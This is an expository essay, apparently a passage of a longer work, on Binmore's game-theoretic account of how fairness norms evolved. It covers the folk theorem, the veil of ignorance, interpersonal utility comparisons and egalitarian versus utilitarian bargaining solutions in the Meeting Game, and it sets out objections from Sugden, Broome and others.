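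The general theorem covers much more than mutual cooperation. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that the others can force on her when she responds as well as she can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because the worst Eve can do to Adam is play hawk, and his best response is to play hawk too. Any pattern of play that gives every player more than the minimax payoff on average is a Nash equilibrium outcome of the repeated game, if the players are patient enough and can see what the others do. Each player follows the pattern as long as the others do, and the others hold anyone who departs from it to the minimax payoff, so nobody gains by departing. Several game theorists discovered this independently in the early 1950s, which is why it is called a folk theorem.

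Players must also find it worthwhile to carry out the punishment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they do, because once each expects the other to play hawk, neither can do better than play hawk too. In other games, punishing someone can also harm the punisher. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, lists as one of Binmore's conditions that retaliation must hurt the cheat without hurting the punishers too much.

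Real punishments are rarely grim. Binmore's closest example is the Antwerp diamond market, where traders hand over stones without contracts and shut out anyone they suspect of dishonesty. Among people who know each other well, the punishment is usually a cooler greeting or a shoulder turned slightly away, and often neither side notices it. Foragers, according to the anthropologists Binmore cites, start by laughing at an offender, then stop talking to him, and expel him only if he persists. In Binmore's view, police and judges are players too, and will enforce the law in the long run only if their incentives lead them to.

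### Too many equilibria

In the 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod popularized the study of cooperation in repeated games with tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Binmore thinks the excitement about it drew attention to the wrong problem. The folk theorem had already shown that repeated games can sustain many kinds of cooperation, which left open how a society chooses among them.

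For instance, Adam and Eve might both play dove, except that in every third round Adam plays hawk while Eve keeps playing dove. He averages 2.33 per round and she averages 1.33. If the chance of another round is 90 per cent, this is a Nash equilibrium. Eve may resent being exploited every third round, but if she retaliates she will get only 1 per round from then on. An arrangement that favours Eve is equally stable. In another equilibrium, they take turns exploiting each other and average 1.5 each, although both would do better by always playing dove.

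Ruling out wasteful arrangements like the last one doesn't help much, because the two lopsided ones are efficient, meaning nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 each is an obvious place to settle because the players are in identical positions. The Meeting Game has no such obvious answer, and Binmore (2001) points out in *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?* that real games are seldom as symmetrical as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

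Even when everyone would prefer the same equilibrium, people can have trouble reaching it. In the Stag Hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, he gets nothing and the other gets 3. Suppose Adam and Eve have always hunted hares, and Adam promises to hunt the stag tomorrow. Eve learns nothing from his promise, because he wants her to hunt the stag whether or not he intends to do so himself. If she does, his payoff rises from 0 to 4 if he is sincere and from 2 to 3 if he is lying. Unless she has another reason to trust him, she may sensibly keep hunting hares.

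Trial and error might eventually move a population to a better equilibrium, but it is slow and may stop at a bad one. People also keep meeting new situations. Two people in a narrow corridor have a second or so to decide who moves, and diners sharing a popular dish have to decide how much each takes before it gets cold. Binmore thinks fairness evolved because it can help people settle such cases quickly and without discussion.

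### The game of life and the game of morals

Binmore describes this process with two games. The game of life is the one people actually play, repeatedly. Its rules are the constraints that nobody can break, such as the laws of physics, the available technology and who has the power to do what. Human laws are not among these rules because people can break them. A social contract is one of the game's equilibria, together with the shared understandings that keep people at that equilibrium.

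The game of morals is imaginary. Rasmusen (1995), in *Review of Game Theory and the Social Contract*, describes it as the game of life with one extra move. Any player may at any time call for everyone to go back behind the veil of ignorance, where their positions in society are reshuffled. Someone who does badly in the reshuffle may call for another. A social contract is fair if nobody would use this move against it.

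Nothing forces anyone to play the game of morals. Adam cannot really become Eve, and he is free to refuse to imagine it. The game can still coordinate people because it only has to single out one equilibrium of the game of life, and that equilibrium is stable without it. A coin toss works the same way. Suppose Adam wants to go to the boxing and Eve to the ballet, but each would rather go with the other than go alone. If they toss a coin, nothing forces them to follow the result, but once Adam expects Eve to follow it, he does best to follow it too.

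In the Meeting Game, suppose that the social indices are equal and that both players have learned to treat the egalitarian solution as fair. Each works out that this solution is location 6 and expects the other to go there. Adam would get 40 instead of 28 if they both went to location 8, but he gets only 4 if he goes there alone. He needs no sense of duty to choose location 6, because he expects Eve to be there.

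This explanation assumes that Adam and Eve both use the procedure, but Adam may have reasons to avoid it. If he could persuade Eve in advance that he would go to location 8 whatever she did, she would do best to join him there. Binmore accepts that people will cheat on a fairness procedure whenever they benefit from it, just as they will cheat on a social contract. He concludes that evolution could have produced only procedures that give nobody a motive to cheat.

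Binmore does not think that people go through the bargaining in their heads. Ślepowroński explains that they take a shortcut by coordinating on the deal that bargaining behind the veil would have produced, and that occasional real appeals to fairness keep the shortcut in line with that bargaining. The game of morals models the result, much as a physicist's equations describe the path of a ball without describing what goes on in the catcher's head.

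Rasmusen thinks Binmore too quickly gave up the option of changing people's payoffs. A society can sometimes gain by doing this, for instance by bringing up children to feel guilty when they cheat. Guilt makes cheating less attractive, and if it works well enough, hardly anyone has to feel it. People behind the veil might well choose such an upbringing, but Binmore doesn't let them. This restriction matters because consciences give a population equilibria it would otherwise lack.

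### Leaders, precedents, markets and plain bargaining

Fairness is only one way to choose an equilibrium. A leader can announce one, and if everybody expects everybody else to obey, obeying is a best reply. This is fast and works in situations that nobody has met before, but a leader has interests of his own and may choose the equilibrium that suits him best. Binmore acknowledges that leaders can choose equilibria, and claims only that people used fairness to choose where there was no dominant leader, as he believes was the case among our foraging ancestors.

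Following precedent takes even less effort. The French drive on the right because they already do, so nobody has to work out which side to use. But a precedent doesn't help in a new situation unless people can see which old one it resembles, and it can keep a society at an equilibrium that has become wasteful.

Ślepowroński complains that Binmore, though an economist, has little to say about markets. Prices coordinate millions of strangers who never imagine themselves in one another's places or compare one another's gains, and no one has shown that fairness norms can work on that scale. But a market needs people who already respect one another's property and keep their contracts, and these practices are part of a social contract. Binmore also observes that markets that open every day are repeated games, so they usually have many equilibria of their own.

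Plain bargaining is the most awkward alternative to fairness for Binmore's theory. Seabright asks why our ancestors could not have selected an equilibrium by haggling, each using whatever bargaining strength they had. Binmore answers that fairness evolved for situations in which people cannot bargain face to face. This is convincing for encounters in a corridor or at a dinner table, where haggling would take longer than the problem is worth. It is less convincing for a lasting arrangement, such as how a band shares its meat, because people who live together have plenty of time to discuss it.

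Ślepowroński concludes that fairness is one of several coordination devices and suits small groups best, while hierarchies, laws and markets do most of the coordinating in large ones. Binmore's account of everyday fairness is compatible with this. But he would also like people to use the original position for large reforms. To support that, he would need to show that it does better than the alternatives, and he has not made the comparison.

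### From sharing food to the original position

Even if fairness selects equilibria, that does not explain why it should work like the original position, which would be a surprising ability for humans to have evolved. Binmore argues that it evolved in small steps from abilities that were useful for other reasons.

Binmore begins with food sharing. An animal that shares when it has plenty and receives when it has nothing is insured against hunger. His main example is vampire bats. A bat that fails to feed for about sixty hours is likely to die, and a hungry one will beg from a roostmate, which sometimes regurgitates blood for it. Ripperger and Carter (2021), in *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*, report that females often feed companions that failed to feed that night, including unrelated ones. According to *Principles of cooperation across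 systems*, the bats in greatest need are the most likely to receive blood, as they should be if sharing works as insurance.

Binmore's explanation also requires bats to reciprocate, helping those that have helped them. Early field studies found a correlation between the help bats gave and the help they received. The review *Reciprocity* recounts how researchers later replicated this finding and extended it in experiments with captive bats. They removed one bat from its group, fasted it for a day and recorded which bats fed it when it returned. Bats may be unusual, though. *Game theory in biology* treats whether animals show strict reciprocity as an open question and cites a survey of animal societies that found firm evidence of it to be rare.

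Human foragers face the same risk. Binmore quotes the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who thought that scarcity makes people generous because anyone might be the next to be in need. Some critics object that early humans were not clever enough to plan such an arrangement. Binmore replies that a habit of sharing can survive because it works, whether or not anyone understands why, just as a motorcyclist solves a hard mathematical problem at every bend without knowing any mathematics.

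A made-up example shows how insurance can lead to something like fairness. Adam and Eve forage separately. Each day one of them, with equal chances, brings home ten pieces of food and the other finds nothing. Eating all ten pieces is worth 12 to either of them, six are worth 11, five are worth 10, four are worth 8, and none is worth 0. If they never share, each averages 6 a day. If they always split the food equally, each gets 10 every day. The lucky one therefore gives up 2 today to protect an arrangement worth 4 more per day than never sharing. By the reasoning of the folk theorem, they can sustain equal sharing if their relationship is likely to continue.

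The two foragers could also sustain a rule under which the finder keeps six pieces, which gives each of them an average of 9.5. Neither knows in the morning who will be lucky, so both prefer the equal split. Binmore calls this ignorance a veil of uncertainty. Unlike Rawls's veil, it is real, and it gives each forager a selfish reason to care about the unlucky one, since she may be unlucky herself.

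However, the veil of uncertainty hides only luck. Suppose the rule is that Adam gets six pieces every day and Eve gets four, whoever finds the food. Eve gets 8 a day, which still beats the 6 she would average on her own, so if she is patient enough this is an equilibrium too. Adam will prefer it to the equal split even when he is uncertain about the day's hunt, because he knows he is Adam. To rule it out, he would have to consider the arrangement as if he might be Eve.

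This is the hardest step in the story. Binmore tries to make it easier to accept by arguing that people already do something similar. A person who plans ahead weighs the interests of several possible future selves, and a hungry self may want different things from a well-fed one. Evolution has also led people to count their relatives' welfare as partly their own, in proportion to how closely they are related. If these two abilities combine, a person can replace one of her possible future selves with another person, and treat that person much as she would treat a sister or a cousin.

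The proposal explains how people could come to imagine being someone else, but it explains less about why they would act on what they imagine. Adam insures his future self because he may really go hungry, and he helps his sister because evolution has made him care about her, but neither motive applies to an unrelated Eve. Binmore has to rely on the explanation he gives for the game of morals, which is that Adam goes along with the result because other people expect it and he would do worse if he alone refused.

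Binmore's last step extends the procedure from relatives to strangers, and it relies on mistakes. People who have dealt only with kin may treat an outsider as kin too, particularly one who has married into the group, because they know no other way to behave. Such a mistake usually harms the people who make it and dies out, since an equilibrium within a family need not be one among strangers. But sometimes they happen to reach an equilibrium of the new game. They can then coordinate with outsiders, and the habit can spread because it benefits them.

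Binmore calls parts of this history a guess. The steps are possible, and evidence from other animals gives the first some support, but he offers no model in which the later ones occur. Seabright makes this complaint about the genetic side of the theory, arguing that a gene for reasoning behind a veil of ignorance would have put its first carriers at a disadvantage against rivals who bargained in their own interest. Binmore could reply that greedy people do worse once most others expect fair shares, just as players who ask for 6 dimes get nothing from those who ask for 5. But fair-minded people have this advantage only once the habit is common, so the reply doesn't answer Seabright's question of how the habit began.

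### Sugden's crossroads

Sugden makes a different objection in his response to Binmore's lecture *The Origins of Fair Play*. He agrees with Binmore that moral rules are products of evolution and that philosophers have no special access to moral truth, but he doubts that evolution produced the original position. Binmore uses who gives way in heavy traffic as one example of everyday fairness, so Sugden considers two drivers approaching a crossroads from opposite directions in Britain. One wants to go straight on and the other wants to turn right across her path.

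If Binmore is correct, drivers behave as if they had worked out the bargain they would strike without knowing which car was theirs, with some allowance for how much each has to gain. Sugden disagrees. He says that whoever reaches the junction first goes first, which means that drivers take turns when there are queues on both roads. He explains this rule much as he explained the driftwood rule, by what people expect of one another and how easily a simple rule carries over to new cases. Those expectations are also enough to make breaking the rule seem unfair, so an imagined contract would add nothing to the explanation.

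Sugden suggests that there are two Binmores. One follows Hume and wants to study the rules people really have. The other is a mathematical game theorist who admires the rational bargainers of Nash and Harsanyi and assumes, without enough evidence, that evolution has produced bargainers like them.

Binmore replies that he holds a single position, but that a Nash equilibrium can be interpreted in two ways, as a rational solution or as a state where evolution settles. A theorist can therefore work out what rational players would do and use the answer to predict what evolution will produce. Binmore grants that this method is speculative. He also agrees with Sugden that social norms usually develop gradually through cultural evolution, but insists that fairness norms are special and that Rawls and Harsanyi discovered something real about them.

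The reply answers the charge of inconsistency, since a follower of Hume may use rational players as a calculating device. But it does not address the crossroads example, where "first to arrive goes first" is a Nash equilibrium on both readings, as are "the more expensive car goes first" and many other rules. The double interpretation explains why a stable rule must be an equilibrium, but it does not support the disputed claim that evolution will select among the equilibria as people behind a veil of ignorance would.

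A better defence is that fixed rules can't cover every case. Chater, Misyak and colleagues (2019), in *Negotiating the traffic*, discuss a driver who must pull into the oncoming lane to get around an obstruction while another car approaches slowly. If the other driver signals a turn, he may be giving way or claiming the same stretch of road, depending on exactly where the turning is. Flashing headlights can mean "go ahead" or "I'm coming". Chater and colleagues doubt that any closed list of rules could cover all such cases. They suggest that each driver asks what the two of them would agree to if they could negotiate, which they call virtual bargaining. They did not test this proposal about how drivers think. It involves no veil of ignorance, because each driver bargains as himself.

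*Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) reviews experimental evidence from other situations. In one series of studies, participants considered whether a man may accept a large sum from a stranger to paint his neighbour's house blue without asking the neighbour. Many thought he may if the money would more than compensate the neighbour, which suggests that they were imagining a deal and not just applying a rule about property. When Trujillo and colleagues varied the stakes in similar problems, about a third of participants kept to the rule, about a third reasoned in terms of a deal, and the rest switched between the two. Awad and colleagues found that people's views on whether someone may jump a queue depended most strongly on what would happen if everyone were always allowed to do it, so even with a first-come rule, people may still consider what a whole group could accept.

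These results suggest a compromise that Le Pargneux also describes, in which people use rules and precedents as low-effort substitutes for bargaining and think about possible agreements when the rules fit badly or a lot is at stake. Fairness reasoning would then still help select equilibria, but it would have a smaller role than Binmore gives it. He claims that all the fairness norms people use successfully in everyday life share the structure of the original position. He predicts that these norms will all respond in the same way to need, effort, ability and social status, but the rule at the crossroads does not depend on any of these.

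Binmore could say that drivers behind a veil of ignorance would have agreed to the rule, since it is quick and favours nobody over time. They probably would have, but that doesn't show that the rule exists because they would have agreed to it. Sugden can explain the rule without the veil, and he can also explain stable rules that no one behind a veil would choose, like the convention that yellows always take 7 dimes and greens take 3.

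## How can one person's gain be weighed against another's?

Anyone who chooses behind a veil of ignorance must decide whether what she would gain if she turned out to be Adam makes up for what she would lose if she turned out to be Eve. In the Meeting Game, Harsanyi's rule leads her to location 8 if Adam's and Eve's units count equally. But those units are arbitrary, and if an economist halved all of Adam's numbers, the same rule would lead her to location 3.

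In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Binmore (2009) quotes the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham's remark that one might as well add 20 apples to 20 pears as add one man's happiness to another's. Many economists think such comparisons are impossible. Binmore believes that if these economists were right, there would be little left to discuss in rational ethics.

People seem to make these comparisons all the time. In an example from Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert wonders which friend would enjoy it most. This compares differences in utility, because it concerns how much each friend would gain. Asking which friend is better off to begin with compares levels. A utilitarian needs to compare only differences, whereas anyone who applies maximin to utility must compare levels. Binmore's egalitarian solution depends on gains over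 the status quo, so it too requires comparing only differences.

### Sympathy, empathy and empathetic preferences

Binmore looks for a standard of comparison in people's ability to imagine being someone else, which he distinguishes from caring about them. He uses "sympathy" to mean identifying with another person so closely that one shares her aims, and "empathy" to mean working out how things look to her, given her tastes and circumstances. A poker player, for example, can empathize with his opponents to win their money without caring about them.

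An empathetic preference ranks being one person in one situation against being another person in another. Suppose Eve is modest, while Adam likes apples and doesn't mind being naked. Someone who would rather be Eve wearing a fig leaf than Adam eating an apple has an empathetic preference. His personal preference might still be for the apple over the fig leaf. He needs more than empathy to rank the two positions, because empathy lets him judge how much Eve wants the fig leaf compared with other things she might have, but not whether her position is better than Adam's.

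Binmore thinks the original position improves on the golden rule, "do as you would be done by", because empathetic preferences allow for differences in taste. The usual objection to the golden rule is that other people may not like what you like. Binmore also suspects that people have empathetic preferences only because they need them to judge fairness.

### Harsanyi's result

Harsanyi found that a person's empathetic preferences amount to little more than a rate of exchange between one person's utility and another's if she meets two conditions. She must be consistent in the sense of expected-utility theory, so that a single numerical scale represents her choices between gambles, including gambles over who she will be. She must also empathize perfectly, so that when she imagines being Adam, she ranks his prospects exactly as he does, and likewise for Eve. Binmore derives this result in a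 chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark.

Suppose first that she imagines being Adam. Her scale must then rank every gamble over his payoffs as his own scale does. Two utility scales that agree about all gambles can differ only in their zero and their unit. If Adam's payoff is *x*ₐ, the value she puts on being Adam is therefore

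*x*ₐ/*w*ₐ + a constant

where *w*ₐ is a positive number. By the same reasoning, the value she puts on being Eve with a payoff of *x*ₑ is

*x*ₑ/*w*ₑ + another constant

The numbers *w*ₐ and *w*ₑ are the social indices. The unit of her own scale is arbitrary too, so only the ratio of the indices matters. If the ratio is 3 to 2, she treats 3 of Adam's units as worth 2 of Eve's.

Her choices behind the veil would reveal the ratio. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether she becomes Adam or Eve, and she must choose between locations 6 and 7. Compared with location 6, location 7 would give her 6 more units if she became Adam and 4 fewer if she became Eve. If she is indifferent, 6/*w*ₐ equals 4/*w*ₑ, so the ratio of *w*ₐ to *w*ₑ is 3 to 2. If she prefers location 7, her index for Adam is less than one and a half times her index for Eve.

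The two constants concern levels, showing whether she would rather be Adam or Eve when each is at the zero of his or her own scale. They don't affect her choice of location, because she faces the same coin toss whichever location she picks. They don't affect the egalitarian solution either, since it depends only on gains over the status quo.

A common objection to Harsanyi's use of gambles to measure gains is that Adam's choices between gambles may show how he feels about risk rather than how much good an outcome does him. The philosopher John Broome, in another chapter of the volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues, is unconvinced, because he doubts that people have any clear prior idea of one gain being twice as good as another. He thinks gambles supply a natural one, much as a pair of scales does for weight. If Adam is just willing to accept two chances of a particular loss in return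 for one chance of a particular gain, the gain counts as twice the size of the loss. Binmore can avoid this dispute because people behind the veil face a gamble, and a scale built from choices between gambles is the right one for predicting what they will choose.

### When a larger index helps and when it hurts

In symbols, with a status quo of (*s*ₐ, *s*ₑ), the egalitarian solution requires that

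(*x*ₐ − *s*ₐ)/*w*ₐ = (*x*ₑ − *s*ₑ)/*w*ₑ

and the utilitarian solution maximizes

*x*ₐ/*w*ₐ + *x*ₑ/*w*ₑ

A larger index helps its holder under the egalitarian solution and hurts him under the utilitarian one. Dividing Adam's gains by a larger number makes each of his units count for less. A utilitarian then has less reason to give him any, while an egalitarian has to give him more before his adjusted gain matches Eve's. The table shows the effect in the Meeting Game.

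| Adam's index to Eve's | Egalitarian solution | Adam's and Eve's gains there | Utilitarian solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Location 4 | 15 and 30 | Location 8 |
| 1 to 1 | Location 6 | 24 and 24 | Location 8 |
| 3 to 2 | Location 7 | 30 and 20 | Any of locations 3 to 8 |
| 9 to 4 | Location 8 | 36 and 16 | Location 3 |

Ślepowroński states the opposite rule, that a large index helps its holder under the utilitarian solution. That is correct for his indices, which multiply payoffs, but the indices here divide them.

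When the ratio is 3 to 2, an egalitarian chooses location 7 and a utilitarian has no objection. In *Egalitarianism versus Utilitarianism*, Binmore (1998) argues that policy disputes between the two camps are pointless until they say how they compare people, because under some standard of comparison they would recommend the same thing.

### Kin and strangers

Harsanyi's result does not determine the rate of exchange. Binmore looks for its origins in the family, using a theory that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in the 1960s. A gene that leads an animal to help its relatives can spread if those relatives are likely to carry copies of it. By Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping when the relative's gain, multiplied by the degree of relationship, exceeds the helper's loss. If Eve is Adam's full cousin, the degree is one eighth, which is the chance that she shares any particular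 gene of his through their common ancestors. Adam should therefore give up one unit of reproductive success for Eve only if she gains more than eight.

Hamilton's rule is simplest when the effects of different individuals' actions add up. Okasha and Martens note in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* that Hamilton's original work assumed they do. The effects don't add up in every game. In the Stag Hunt, Adam's decision to hunt the stag is worth 4 to Eve if she hunts it too, but only 1 if she hunts hares.

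Binmore guesses that people have an inborn tendency to estimate how closely they are related to those around them, and to use the estimate when comparing their relatives' situation with their own. But a shared pair of indices is hard to derive from kinship. If Adam and Eve are cousins who both follow Hamilton's rule, each gives more weight to their own gains than to the other's, so they have different standards.

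It is also unclear how a kinship weight should translate into an index. If Adam counts each of Eve's units as one eighth of his own, he in effect gives her an index eight times his. Under the egalitarian solution, she would then gain eight times as much as he does, even though he cares less about her than about himself. If the degree of relationship served directly as her index, she would gain an eighth as much as he does. The second reading better fits Binmore's description of the indices as measures of a person's worth, but it does not follow from Hamilton's rule.

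Binmore's explanation for strangers is cultural. He thinks that when early humans treated outsiders as kin, social convention determined how close a relative each outsider counted as. Children learn the local standard by watching and copying how older people settle matters such as who washes how many dishes, and they acquire empathetic preferences that fit what they see. People also tend to copy those who do well, so the indices can change over time.

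Standards can therefore differ between cultures and between situations within a culture. Binmore mentions the poor relation at an eighteenth-century dinner table, who would have been in trouble if he had taken too much of his favourite dish. His index was low because of his social position. Binmore compares this variation to language. He thinks all human languages share a deep structure, but the Japanese and the French speak differently because their histories differ.

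### Would informed people agree?

Harsanyi's result gives each person a private standard for weighing one person's gain against another's. Adam might think the right ratio is 9 to 4 while Eve thinks it is 1 to 1. If they bargain behind the veil with different standards, Binmore knows of no neat description of the deal they would reach. His utilitarian and egalitarian results both require them to share a standard. Combining private standards into a common one is also difficult. Binmore cites a proof by Aanund Hylland that the only methods meeting the usual conditions of social choice theory are essentially dictatorial, so that one person's standard prevails.

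Harsanyi thought that everyone who compares people's gains is trying to estimate the same standard. People's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experience. In his view, these influences and the resources available to a person determine how much utility he enjoys, through psychological laws that are the same for everyone. To compare the value of a new car to himself with that of a new sailboat to a friend, Harsanyi would ask how much he would enjoy the boat if he had taken up sailing and had his friend's skill. He admitted that we know little about these laws and can make serious mistakes, for instance about people who claim to love abstract art that we don't enjoy. But he did not think the risk of error makes the comparisons meaningless.

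Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that Harsanyi confused the causes of a preference with the things it is about. Suppose that a woman cares more about comfort and less about excitement as she gets older. If *c* is the amount of comfort in her life and *e* the amount of excitement, this formula might represent her preferences at age *t*:

(*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*

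The formula represents how she ranks mixtures of comfort and excitement at each age, but not whether she would rather be 50 or 80. Suppose log *c* is 2 and log *e* is 1. The formula then gives 1.5 at age 50 and 1.8 at age 80. If we multiply it by 100/*t*, it still ranks every mixture correctly for each age, but it now gives 3 at age 50 and 2.25 at age 80.

Harsanyi's psychological laws have the same limitation. If we knew these laws well enough, we could work out what a person with a given nature and upbringing prefers, but we still could not rank her life against that of someone with a different nature and upbringing. Broome would rather be an academic than a financial adviser because he values contributing to knowledge, and he expects that an adviser who values an opulent life would prefer the opposite. He knows that he would share her values if he were her, but he doesn't want to have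 them. Even a complete explanation of why the two disagree would not give them a common preference.

More information might not help either, since Broome doubts that he or the adviser is mistaken about anything. If there were a fact about which life is better, fully informed people might agree, but only because they recognized that fact, so the comparison would no longer be based on their preferences.

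Philosophers call these preferences over whole lives extended preferences, and some have tried to defend them. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, replaces empathy with sympathy and lets different observers have different standards. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think the idea makes more sense than critics have supposed. But they argue that any theory of well-being based on it will conflict with the ordinary view that people are better off when they get what they prefer, allow too few comparisons, or have other odd implications.

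Binmore can accept most of Broome's argument, because he also rejects Harsanyi's way of deriving a common standard. In Harsanyi's version, people behind the veil forget even their empathetic preferences and must form new ones. Because they are all rational and in identical situations, they all form the same ones. Binmore says this is like asking someone to pole-vault without a pole. In his own version, people forget who they are but keep the standards they learned from their culture. They agree only if imitation has already made those standards similar, much as speakers of a language agree about what its words mean.

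Broome replies that this would explain why people make the same comparisons but would give them no grounds for making them. Binmore wouldn't disagree, since he describes how people judge fairness and does not claim that their standard is correct. However, he thinks the standard will eventually reflect bargaining power, and such a standard may deserve little respect.

Broome's example also challenges the claim that standards converge, because the academic and the adviser live in the same society and still disagree. Some of their disagreement is about which life is better overall, and this part doesn't harm Binmore's theory. It affects only the constants in Harsanyi's result, so the two could still agree on how many of her units are worth one of his. But someone who thinks little of an opulent life may also think little of what an adviser gains from a bigger house.

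According to Ślepowroński, Binmore claims only that people make very similar comparisons when they are alike in culture, social status and personality. His model also requires each party to know the other's standard. Both conditions are plausible for housemates deciding who washes the dishes, but much less so for strangers from different cultures, who could both reason behind a veil of ignorance and still sincerely disagree about which division is fair.

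## Why does an agreement nobody enforces share gains in proportion instead of maximizing their sum?

Even if Adam and Eve share a standard of comparison, Binmore argues that the deal they choose behind the veil of ignorance depends on whether anyone will enforce it. They choose the utilitarian solution if someone will and the egalitarian one if nobody will. Binmore (1989), in *Social Contract I*, had already listed three difficulties with Harsanyi's version of the original position. Two concern the symmetry between the parties and the source of their standard of comparison, and the third is why people should feel bound by a contract they only imagine negotiating.

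### A deal that someone enforces

In his chapter of the volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues, Binmore imagines a philosopher-king who is all-powerful and entirely benign. The king has no wealth of his own to hand out. He only makes Adam and Eve carry out what they agreed behind the veil, once they know who they are. They benefit from him because people often vote for a goal and then against the means of reaching it.

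Behind the veil, each party has an even chance of turning out to be Adam or Eve. If the social indices are equal, each values a location in the Meeting Game at the average of the two gains there. The table shows this average for the eight locations where both gain. The last column shows who would want to draw identities again after learning which one they got.

| Location | Adam's and Eve's gains | Average gain | Who would want a new draw |
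|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 and 34 | 18 | Adam |
| 3 | 12 and 32 | 22 | Adam |
| 4 | 15 and 30 | 22.5 | Adam |
| 5 | 18 and 28 | 23 | Adam |
| 6 | 24 and 24 | 24 | Nobody |
| 7 | 30 and 20 | 25 | Eve |
| 8 | 36 and 16 | 26 | Eve |
| 9 | 40 and 6 | 23 | Eve |

The average is highest at location 8, so both parties prefer it. Binmore also lets them make the location depend on which party ends up in which role, which could favour the same party in both cases. But the two gains never add up to more than 52, so the parties' average gains can't either. If they bargain as equals, they maximize the product of these averages, which is largest when each is 26. They can reach that only by choosing location 8 in both cases.

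When the indices are unequal, each party values an arrangement at half the sum of the two rescaled payoffs, plus a constant, so both want to maximize this sum. This is Harsanyi's utilitarian result, and Binmore accepts it for people who have to keep their agreement.

### A deal that nobody enforces

Without the king, nobody enforces the agreement. The person who turns out to be Eve gains only 16 at location 8. She agreed to that location because it was worth 26 on average, but she now knows she won't get 36. Binmore asks why she wouldn't call for another coin toss. Under the same deal, a new toss would give her an even chance of 36 or 16, which is better than a certain 16.

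At every location except 6, someone has the same reason to call for a new draw. At location 7, Eve gains 20 and could expect 25 from a new draw. At location 5, Adam gains 18 and could expect 23. At location 6, each gains 24, and a new draw would give each of them 24 again.

The calculation leaves out the further appeals that Rasmusen describes. If Eve becomes Adam at location 8, the new Eve will have the same complaint, so neither can count on an average of 26. The outcome would depend on how much the players lose with each appeal. Location 6 is the only efficient deal at which nobody has a reason to make the first appeal.

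Binmore's formal condition is that each party must expect the same payoff whichever way the coin falls. The parties cannot escape this condition by letting the location depend on the coin. Suppose the first party gains 30 as Adam and the second gains 20 as Eve, as at location 7. For neither to want a new toss, the first must also gain 30 as Eve while the second gains 20 as Adam. That is impossible, because when Eve gains 30, Adam can gain at most 15. Among the pairs of gains that would still be possible if Adam and Eve swapped them, 24 each has the largest product, so the parties choose location 6. Each expects 2 units less than under the enforced deal.

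Location 8 is an equilibrium of the Meeting Game, so meeting there needs no enforcer. Binmore's requirement is stricter, because he also wants the procedure that selects the equilibrium to be self-policing. Seabright describes a weaker condition, that those who do badly should not want to walk away from the social contract altogether. At location 8, Eve would lose her gain of 16 by walking away, so she stays. The worse-off person at every other location in the table would also lose by leaving, so Eve's option of leaving cannot explain why the deal should be egalitarian. That result depends on her being able to demand a new draw.

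### The difference principle on a new scale

If the indices are unequal, the parties compare rescaled gains. Nobody wants a new draw when

(*x*ₐ − *s*ₐ)/*w*ₐ = (*x*ₑ − *s*ₑ)/*w*ₑ

and the parties choose the best feasible deal that meets this condition. This is the egalitarian solution. In the Meeting Game, it is also the deal that makes the smaller of the two rescaled gains as large as possible, because along the efficient deals one person can gain more only if the other gains less. Binmore therefore identifies it with Rawls's difference principle, applied to rescaled gains in utility instead of to shares of primary goods.

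Philosophical Disquisitions' *Egalitarian and Utilitarian Social Contracts* (2010) works through the Meeting Game with indices of 2 and 1, so that two of one person's units are worth one of the other's. If Adam has the larger index, the utilitarian solution is location 3, where he gains 12 and Eve gains 32. The egalitarian solution lies between locations 7 and 8, so they have to alternate, meeting at location 8 five days a week and at location 7 on the other two to get the exact ratio. Adam then gains about 34 on average and Eve about 17, nearly the reverse of their gains under the enforced utilitarian solution.

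Rawls reached his principle by having the parties use maximin. Binmore works out what they would agree to if they did so and the philosopher-king enforced the deal. The set of possible deals is the same as when nobody enforces anything, because people who look only at the worse of their two possible identities give no weight to the better one. But the parties then choose a deal that makes being Adam exactly as good as being Eve, which may not give the two equal gains. The deal is an egalitarian solution if Eve's gain is measured from the payoff that would make her as well off as Adam is with no deal. Binmore calls this status quo nonsensical and takes it as a sign that maximin is the wrong rule. A follower of Rawls could reply that it makes sense to care how well off people end up.

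The same issue affects the redraw argument. Suppose Adam is hungry and Eve is comfortable before they make any deal. Even if each gains 24 units, whoever turns out to be Adam may still wish to be Eve and call for a new draw. To get equal gains, Binmore needs to assume that neither party would rather be the other if there were no deal. He justifies this briefly by saying that similar considerations apply to the status quo, presumably because nobody is committed to the result of the coin toss there either. But real people often start from very unequal positions, and those who start badly prefer the other position. The assumption excludes these people, so the argument doesn't show what a fair deal would be for them.

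Dore (1997), in *On Playing Fair*, concluded that Binmore's derivation of the maximin principle offered the first real alternative to a utilitarian solution. It is an alternative in that Binmore, unlike Rawls, keeps orthodox decision theory. But he replaces Rawls's questionable rule of choice with two assumptions that also need defending, one about the status quo and one about the right to a new draw.

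### Strains of commitment and natural duty

Rawls also worried about whether people could keep the agreement, a problem he called the strains of commitment. *The strains of commitment* (Waldron, 2015) quotes Rawls's view that the parties "cannot enter into agreements that may have consequences they cannot accept". On some readings, this is central to his argument against average utilitarianism. A society that maximizes average utility might take away some people's liberty, or leave them very poor, because others gain more. Someone who might end up among those who lose out cannot agree to this in good faith.

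Binmore says that he takes this concern to its logical extreme, but his test is quite different. Rawls rejects a deal if someone might be unable to live with it, whereas Binmore rejects it if someone would gain by reopening it, which rules out even small departures from equal rescaled gains. Eve gains 16 at location 8, and nothing in the example suggests that she would find this hard to bear, so Rawls's argument would give her no reason to reject it.

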